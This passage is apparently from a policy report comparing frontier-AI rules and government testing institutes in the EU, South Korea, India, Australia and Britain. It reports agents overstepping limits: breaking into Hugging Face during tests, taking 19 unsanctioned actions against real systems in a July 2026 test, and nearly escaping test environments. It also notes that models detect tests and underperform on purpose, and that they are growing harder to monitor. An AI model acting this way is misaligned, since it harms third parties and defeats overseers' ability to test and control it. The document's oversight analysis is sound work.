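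Article 55 leaves many details unspecified, including how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to fill in the detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

The code is voluntary, but developers that refuse to sign it have the same legal duties. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act, and the EU promises such companies less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying, in the words of *Article 55*.

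OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the code's signatories. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it.

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it will identify and manage systemic risks. Under Commitment 8 of the code, the developer must also assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these terms by drawing on practice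 in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for developers. A foreign regulator could use such a document to ask a frontier developer which executive was responsible for a failed safeguard, which few outside governments are in a position to do.

The code also gives deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, which vary with the harm:

| Serious incident | First report due within |
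|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines apply to the developer, unlike India's six-hour rule for victims. OpenAI notified the EU under the act after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. India learned of intrusions into its own companies because the developers volunteered the information. Even a strict reading of the European rules would not have helped India much, because the reports go to the AI Office and European authorities.

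The reporting rules have other weaknesses. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and others (2026), who compared California's SB 53 with the EU's act and found that neither law requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to count. A developer might therefore see the same agent nearly escape its test environment ten times without having to tell anyone.

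### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to continue alongside its new powers, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

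The case of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, showed the limits of relying on goodwill. OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models, but European institutions were still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. A spokesperson said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, IAPP reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

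Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the European market.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, or refusing access to a model. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a fine for a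 dangerous model by hiding the evidence.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is too late, since the press had reported the requests by the 26th. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

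The EU sent two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. In the other, the EU asked companies how they complied with copyright rules if they had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal discussions. Mondaq applies the figure of more than 30 to the copyright requests alone, whereas Borak applies it to all the requests, so the figure does not show that the EU questioned 30 frontier developers about safety.

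The requests to model developers look binding, though this is slightly uncertain because they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. The power to request information about the models themselves comes from a separate article of the act, and failing to comply with a request made under it is a ground for a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, had also said beforehand that such requests would become mandatory in August.

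By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some from Chinese companies, Arab48 reported. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many safety incidents they had recently had, where the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

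A regulator ought to ask these questions, but the answers come from the companies under investigation. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers made this criticism. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

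Verification requires staff. The AI Office had more than 140 people in spring 2026, just over 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare noted in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office has also opened secure channels for companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of a breach, and for whistleblowers, such as an engineer who knows that a test result is false and could be more useful than a long questionnaire.

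### South Korea's smaller penalties

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it can cover a Californian developer with no office in Seoul.

The heaviest duties are in Article 32. Operators of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The presidential decree that accompanies the act limits these duties to systems that meet three conditions:

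1. training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
2. the system uses the most advanced AI technology; and
3. its risks could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

All three conditions must apply, so in South Korea a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not covered by Article 32, however dangerous it is. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

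Article 30 is weaker because it deals mainly with government support for testing and certification, and only directs companies working with "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in healthcare or lending, to try to obtain certification in advance. This supports the statement in Schwab and colleagues' abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Article 32 is closer to the European duty, but it calls for risk assessment in general and does not prescribe adversarial testing.

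A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of several size thresholds. These include annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), annual revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, and an average of at least a million daily users in the country. The first threshold alone would cover most large American developers. The representative submits the safety results to the ministry, and the law treats the representative's breaches of these duties as the company's own.

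The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company can be fined for failing to appoint a representative, failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, or disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a breach. A developer that neglects its risk assessment would therefore face a fine only if the ministry found the problem and the developer ignored an order to fix it. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so they could begin in January 2027 at the earliest.

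For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is roughly 30,000 times South Korea's. The Korean government chose low penalties to avoid discouraging an AI industry it wants to build up. The Korean duties may still have some effect, because a large company may not want to defy a ministry publicly in a valuable market, and the representative gives officials someone to question. But if persuasion fails, the law gives the ministry little to threaten a frontier developer with.

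### What a compute threshold catches

The choice between the two thresholds affects which models are covered. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute from public information, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 at about 4.6 × 10^26. Neither company has published an exact figure.

For a third model, DeepSeek-V3, released in China in December 2024, the developer published enough information for anyone to work out the total. A standard approximation is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for any given token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

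6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold of 10^25 | South Korean threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Above, by a factor of 2 | Below, at one fifth |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above, by a factor of 46 | Above, by a factor of 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below, at one third | Below, at about 3 percent |

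The table compares only computation and leaves aside when each law took effect. The EU would presume that GPT-4 and Grok-3 carry systemic risk. South Korea would exclude GPT-4 and apply its other two conditions to Grok-3.

A law with a threshold of 10^25 operations would apply automatically to the original GPT-4 but not to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used about a sixth as much computation as OpenAI, yet its model matched or beat the original GPT-4 on many tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4 and DeepSeek reported 88.5 percent for its model. The companies ran their own tests, so the small difference means little, but the models were at least comparable.

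Better training methods explain much of this. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would have required:

2 × 10^25 ÷ 2^(21/8) ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is very close to the figure for DeepSeek-V3, but partly by luck, because the estimate of eight months could plausibly have been five or fourteen. The direction of the trend is much more certain than its rate. If the trend continued for another two years, the computation a developer would need to match GPT-4 would fall by about another factor of eight, to 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

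Two other techniques weaken the link between computation and ability, as LexisNexis pointed out in *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025). In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model gains abilities that took far more computation to produce the first time. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, which can greatly improve its mathematics and programming with a modest amount of computation beyond the original training run. A model can also do better on hard problems if it works on them for longer after release, and a threshold for training computation does not count that work.

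EU lawmakers anticipated part of the problem. *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve, and for benchmarks to supplement it. Lowering the threshold would bring in efficient models like DeepSeek-V3, but also many less capable models trained with more computation. The Commission's power to designate individual models is a better remedy, provided it has people who can identify which models warrant designation.

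Compute still works well as an early warning, because the largest runs usually produce the models with the most new abilities. A government could reasonably use it to decide which developers must notify it, then capability tests to decide which must do more. A law that makes a compute threshold a necessary condition, as South Korea's does, will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year unless the government keeps lowering the threshold.

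### Bills elsewhere and Australia's plan

Several other middle powers are considering laws that would apply to AI developers or providers. Brazil's Senate approved a broad AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Chile is also working on a general AI law, and Schwab and colleagues regard both countries as ahead of several G7 members in legislating. Kenya and Nigeria also have draft laws. None of the four bills had become law when the researchers finished collecting data at the end of July 2026, so they imposed no duties on frontier developers at that point.

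Kenya and Nigeria will find it harder than the EU to make developers comply, because their markets are worth much less to a frontier developer. They could make compliance easier by accepting the documents that developers already prepare for the EU. They would have no influence over what the documents contain, but they would see risk assessments that they could not otherwise obtain.

Australia has said it will legislate but has not yet said who the law will cover. The government has created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, announced mandatory national standards and indicated that a bill will come to Parliament in early 2027. It has ruled out a single AI law for the whole economy. When the prime minister announced the standards, he did not say who would have to follow them. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, expected them to cover at least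 AI companies and data centre developers.

In August 2026 both houses of the Australian Parliament set up a joint committee on AI, with government and opposition support. The committee was to examine whether existing laws are adequate, along with national security, copyright and control over data, and to report by 30 November. Webb and colleagues thought it might also consider whether frontier developers should have new licensing and transparency duties for the Australian content they use in training. Australia could easily enforce standards for data centres within its borders, but standards for a model trained in Texas would face the same problems as any other extraterritorial rule.

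### India's 2024 advisory

India briefly tried to control which models developers release. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, MeitY told internet platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still under test, and to label the models' output as possibly unreliable. The ministry acted shortly after Google's Gemini caused a political row with its answer to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

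Start-up founders and investors objected that the rule would make small companies wait for permission. Within days, the minister of state for IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. Lawyers questioned whether an advisory could create a licensing requirement. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the need for permission but kept the labelling requirement.

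The advisory had practical faults as well as legal ones. It did not define an unreliable model, give a test that a developer could pass or name a body with the expertise to run one. Every language model makes mistakes, so a literal reading would have covered every model. A law could fix the problem of legal authority, but the government would still have to say what it was testing for.

### The law that India announced in October 2026

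For the next two years, the government's position was that existing laws and voluntary norms were enough. It changed course on 8 October 2026, when the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. According to Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026), he said the framework would put safety first, deal with deepfakes and include skills training. He also called for a "techno-legal solution", the government's term for combining law with technical safeguards, and wanted industry to take responsibility for managing the problems. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that he went further on 23 October, saying AI's risks now justified a law.

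Those are the minister's public statements, and they do not mention a special regime for frontier models. That idea comes from officials who spoke to NDTV without being named. They described several options, each of which would require something different from the government:

| Option | What the developer would do | What India would need |
|---|---|---|
| A separate tier for frontier models | Meet extra duties for its most capable models only | A definition based on compute, capability or both |
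| Sandbox testing | Test the model in a controlled environment before wider release | People able to judge the tests |
| Vetting before release | Show that its safeguards are adequate before launch | A body with the power to refuse and a deadline for deciding |
| Limits on functions or users | Switch off risky features or restrict who can use them | A way to check the limits from outside |

The right-hand column is inference, since the officials did not give that much detail. They did acknowledge that defining a frontier model would be a central difficulty and that computing power alone would not capture every risk.

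Vetting would take India further than the EU, which lets a developer release a model on its own assessment. It would give India the most control over the models sold there, but slow vetting would also do the most economic harm, because Indian companies could wait months for a new model that foreign competitors were already using. Vetting would also do little about open-weight models, which Indian users can download from abroad. Sandbox testing is an easier first step, but the sandbox has to keep agents away from real systems. In the incidents that NDTV describes, agents reached such systems because their test environments had internet access or flaws that let them obtain it.

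The officials gave a constitutional reason for wanting a statute. They said the United States had used executive power to restrict access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but "the Indian system does not allow that". The 2024 advisory supports their point, since it was an attempt to impose a permission requirement without a statute and lasted two weeks.

Other unnamed officials described a more modest plan in NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*. They said the government would use existing legislation where it could, fill gaps in it, set up a liability framework and develop testing standards, rather than start with a standalone AI regime. They said the consultation paper was still in internal vetting and would go to other ministries and then to the public before anyone drafted a law. Sources for NDTV Profit, however, said the draft law was in its final stages and that the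 government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. Both accounts could be partly true if different groups in the government were working at different speeds. Until the ministry publishes a text, neither is good evidence of what the law will contain.

### Sector rules or a frontier tier

The MeitY official who wanted sector regulators to go ahead also told Hindustan Times that overarching guidance from the ministry "affects different sectors differently". That need not rule out a narrow set of duties for frontier developers, because a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities does not depend on which sector buys it. India could let the Reserve Bank decide when a lender may rely on a model, and also pass a frontier law requiring the developer to report dangerous abilities and serious incidents to the Indian government.

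The officials who spoke to NDTV worried that a broad definition of frontier AI would burden Indian start-ups and researchers. A rough calculation suggests that a compute threshold could avoid this. Suppose that an Indian laboratory obtained 4,000 of the processors in the national pool for two months, that each could perform about 10^15 operations a second, and that training ran at 40 percent of full speed:

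4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Even that run, which would be very large by Indian standards, falls just below the EU's threshold and is less than a tenth of South Korea's. India could set its threshold at 10^25 and affect almost no domestic developers for now. It would also need the power to designate efficient foreign models that fall below the threshold.

NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that India's caution about regulating technology had caused long delays and that the country needed a robust AI law soon. She called the use of the intermediary rules a useful stopgap, but wanted the law to cover anyone who uses AI and to define specific crimes. Her proposals would deter people from misusing models. They would not require developers to test their models, so they complement a frontier tier but do not replace it.

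### The delayed consultation paper

The month Vaishnaw had allowed for the consultation paper ended in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) that the paper was still not out. The ministry said the delay was because advanced models were changing.

NDTV Profit's sources had expected a 60-day consultation and possibly a bill in the Budget Session of Parliament, which usually begins around the end of January. Even if the ministry had published the paper the day after the delay was reported, a 60-day consultation would have run until 5 February 2027. A bill in that session would be possible, then, only if the ministry already had a draft and changed little in response to the consultation.

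New models will keep appearing, so waiting for the technology to settle could delay the law indefinitely. Parliament could instead legislate the lasting duties, such as testing, reporting incidents and appointing a representative, and let the government set the technical threshold in secondary legislation. The EU's AI Act works this way, and the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations without amending the rest of the law.

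## Public institutes that test foreign models

India can ask a developer for a model to test without waiting for an AI law. Britain has worked this way since November 2023, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Ten other countries have since created similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). These institutes mostly rely on companies agreeing to take part.

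### What a government gains by testing for itself

A government that regulates AI models but doesn't test them learns about them mainly from the companies that sell them. Even the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to a model, began by sending questionnaires. A public testing institute can give a model a task and count how often it succeeds. The result doesn't depend on the developer being candid, and the government can investigate questions that the developer had no reason to ask, such as whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Tamil.

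When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model only to selected organisations because of its cyber abilities. Governments without their own testers had to judge the risk from Anthropic's description. The British institute tested the model in simulated attacks and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that it was too early to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Such a specific finding helps officials decide which organisations to warn first.

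Voluntary testing can also start quickly. Australia announced its institute in November 2025. In a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. He named neither the models nor the partners, so it is hard to judge how thorough the testing was. Even so, the institute started quickly compared with the EU, which took two years after passing its AI Act to begin enforcing it against developers.

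An institute also brings people into government who can tell a good test from a bad one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with recruiting top technical staff despite paying less than private companies. A regulator could draw on the same people later, and Mangalwedhe recommended that India set up an institute first and then a regulator.

### How pre-deployment testing works

Before pre-deployment testing starts, the institute and the developer must agree on which version of the model the testers will get, how long they will have it, how they will protect it and what they may publish. In Britain, these agreements are voluntary. The science department, DSIT, reported that the country's institute had signed them with the major frontier developers and tested more than 30 advanced models.

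The kind of access largely determines what testers can find:

| Access | What testers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary users, and how easily they can get round its safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Version without safeguards | The most that the model can do for someone who defeats or removes the safeguards | How well the safeguards work |
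| Internal information, such as training methods and the developer's own test results | Whether the model saw similar tasks in training, and where to look for problems | Anything the developer leaves out |

The British institute can test models with developers' cyber filters switched off because the companies treat it as a trusted partner. A newer institute might have to start with the public interface and build trust before getting deeper access.

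In cyber tests, a model attacks a practice system, and the testers can see whether it got in. Biological tests are harder to design because testers can't safely let a user attempt the dangerous task itself. One method is a human uplift test, in which two groups of volunteers attempt the same harmless task, one with the model and the other with ordinary sources such as the internet, and the testers compare how well they do. Schwab and colleagues found this method in only two of the documents they mapped, the EU's Code of Practice and the British institute's 2024 account of its approach. Recruiting and running two groups could easily take longer than a developer is willing to delay a release.

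Testers measure a model's autonomy by estimating the longest task it can finish without help. For cyber tasks, the British institute measures length by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all of them and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

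The developer can use the results to fix faults before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests. The institute also publishes some of its findings and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. Other governments see only what is public unless they have their own arrangement. In May 2026, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes covering testing methods, expertise and intelligence on risks.

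### The British institute's cyber results

One of the AI Security Institute's two main kinds of cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

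A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to combine many such skills. The institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached them.

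Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, a rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

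These ranges are easier to attack than real networks in some important ways, because nobody defends them and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. But the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving as they approached the cap, so a well-funded attacker might get better results from them.

The institute has also used its measure of task length to estimate how fast these abilities are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second, a large difference for a government planning its defences. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

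The models also came close to the test's upper limit. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. A test that a model always passes can't measure further improvement, so the institute is building harder ranges with active defences. A new institute would need people who can keep building harder tests, because a set it bought or borrowed could be obsolete within a year.

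### The 122 test runs of July 2026

In July 2026 the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber filters off and internet access so that agents could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. Staff contained the incident within about an hour and reviewed every run. In ten of the runs, they found the 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and systems that Schwab and colleagues cite.

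| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* gives the totals for the first two models, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction. Mythos 5 took such actions in about a fifth of its runs, but that is not a rate to expect in ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The institute had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. The misconfiguration does not fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

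The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said several cases came close. It has contacted those affected and plans an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

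The British public learned from this that two leading models could act against real people without being told to, and the information came from a public body with no product to protect. But the institute's own test created the danger. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Before testing agents, any government should set up network controls and live monitoring, and decide how to tell other countries if its tests reach systems there. India was in much the same position as those countries when it found out about intrusions from tests.

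### Seven institutes compared

The British institute is far better funded than most of its counterparts. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year for the four years to 2029/30, or £240 million over those four years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It did not say over what period, but the money would raise the budget by half if spread over the same four years.

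Reports of Australia's budget differ slightly. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, gives A$29.4 million over four years. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reported A$29.9 million from a Senate hearing, including A$3.5 million for the financial year then under way. The Senate figure is probably better because the responsible minister answered questions at the hearing. Britain had planned to spend more than fifteen times either amount, even before the October increase.

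Weatherall also puts Singapore's budget at about A$11 million a year. The institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government launched in 2022 with S$50 million. If that money was meant to last five years, it comes to S$10 million a year, or roughly A$11 million, so the figure looks plausible. But the grant was for a research centre with wider interests than frontier models. Weatherall's figure for Canada, A$50 million over five years, is probably in the wrong currency. The Canadian government announced C$50 million, which is worth a little more.

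| Country | Budget and staff | Agreements and access | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in 2026; more than 100 technical staff | Voluntary access agreements with the major developers | None, and no statutory mandate |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, before a planned expansion | Developers take part by agreement; pact with Australia | None |
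| Japan | Part of a larger public IT agency | Developers take part by agreement | None |
| Singapore | About S$10 million a year; based at a university | Government has promised to test frontier models | None |
| South Korea | Part of a larger state research institute | Member of the international network of institutes | None; the science ministry enforces the AI act |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years; still recruiting in 2026 | Agreements with the UK and Canada; tests with technical partners | None; it advises regulators |
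| India | Director's post advertised in May 2026 | Partnerships planned with Indian universities and companies | None |

An institute's results don't depend only on its budget, because institutes can share methods, and several have run joint tests. The British institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so smaller institutes don't have to build their own. They still have to pay for computing time and for people who understand the results. About A$7 million a year might support a few dozen specialists, which is enough to test some models well but not every important release.

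### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced India's institute in January 2025. A central office within the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, would coordinate work by universities, research institutions and companies in a "hub and spoke" design. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) lists eight projects the mission had already selected and a second call for proposals on watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection.

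The design suits a country with a lot of engineering talent spread across many institutions. A university in Chennai could develop Tamil safety tests while another group worked on deepfakes. The design is less suited to frontier testing, because a developer might trust a single secure office with a model that has no safeguards but is unlikely to trust a dozen campuses. The hub would therefore need its own testers and computers, as well as giving out grants.

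The government advertised for a director only in May 2026, sixteen months after the institute was announced. According to IndiaAI's job description, *Director*, the appointee would finalise the institute's scope, get the hub and spokes working, recruit a team and oversee the evaluation of AI systems "developed and deployed in India". Read literally, this excludes foreign models. The phrase probably means systems either built or used in India, but even then it would not clearly cover a foreign model before release. The director could settle this when finalising the scope.

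In September the mission advertised another post, for a manager whose duties would include supporting the institute's "establishment and build-out" (IndiaAI, *General Manager*). On 7 October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that it had 13 safety projects and would add more once the government had formally constituted the institute (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks, says IndiaAI Mission COO*). Schwab and colleagues count India among the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, so at least one of the eleven bodies had yet to be fully set up.

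Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained at the same event that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Others say work on Indian benchmarks is under way. India can still run tests developed elsewhere, but these will mostly miss harms particular to Indian languages, castes or public services.

Indian researchers could already do a good deal of testing without anyone's permission. They can question closed models through the public interface, within the developers' terms of use, to see how well the safeguards work in Hindi or Bengali. They can also download open-weight models, remove the safeguards and test the models fully. The British AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. By testing open models,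 India could therefore measure roughly what closed frontier models could do half a year before. The results would come too late to influence a closed model's release, but would still be useful to a bank deciding how to defend itself.

Rudra Chaudhuri, a vice president at the Global Innovation Square initiative, gave four reasons in Hindustan Times for getting the institute working quickly. No Indian body focuses solely on independently testing the models that reach Indian users. The armed forces need to check systems before they rely on them. Indian negotiators need evidence if they are to influence international standards. India could also become the first trusted source of benchmarks for developing countries. He compared the institute's importance to that of India's space agency.

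His first reason is the most persuasive, because it concerns work that nobody else is likely to do and that needs little cooperation from developers. The military reason is sound, but the armed forces could insist on testing through their own contracts. The institute would gain influence over standards after it had published work that other countries wanted to use.

An associate dean at the Gokhale Institute of Politics and Economics made a different argument in Business Standard in August. He suggested an independent evaluator modelled on Britain's, because India's payment system, hospitals and telecom networks could all come to depend on a few foreign models. No single sector regulator covers that shared dependence, which is a strong reason for a central institute. But the British institute is part of the science department and is independent mainly of the companies. India would have to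 decide whether it also wanted an evaluator that could publish findings awkward for MeitY, which both promotes and oversees AI.

### Access that depends on goodwill

The British institute has already found that voluntary access is fragile. In September 2026, according to the institute's letter, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its new Mythos 5.1 model. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on two unnamed people, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them.

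On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described this as a resumption after the Trump administration had blocked all foreign testers. Other reports mention only a request to two companies, and British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan did not say whether the institute could now test Mythos 5.1. He was confident about testing the newest models, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him conceding that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

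Even Britain, a close American ally with the most respected institute of its kind, had to negotiate, though supporters of voluntary testing can point out that diplomacy worked within weeks. India has a larger market to offer but lacks Britain's record of protecting unreleased models. Export controls could also cut off either country's access. An institute should therefore keep testing public and open-weight models so that it still has something to report if developers stop cooperating.

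Even when access continues, developers choose which models to submit. A company could offer a model it expects to do well and keep a more troubling one for internal use. It could also submit an early version and release a stronger one, and the two Mythos Preview checkpoints show that the version matters. An institute can't force a company to submit everything, but it could publish a list of the models it has tested, with the dates, exact versions and kind of access. Buyers would then notice when a major model was missing.

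Time is another constraint. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests save time, but they mostly find problems that someone has anticipated. An institute can partly compensate by testing a model again after release, when it has no deadline, but by then the developer cannot recall an open-weight model.

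### Models that behave differently under test

Weatherall notes that in some experiments, AI models detected that they were being tested and underperformed. If a model did this in a government's test, officials could wrongly conclude that it was safe. A related problem is that the British institute could not establish when the agents in the July incident were treating their targets as real and when they were treating them as part of an exercise.

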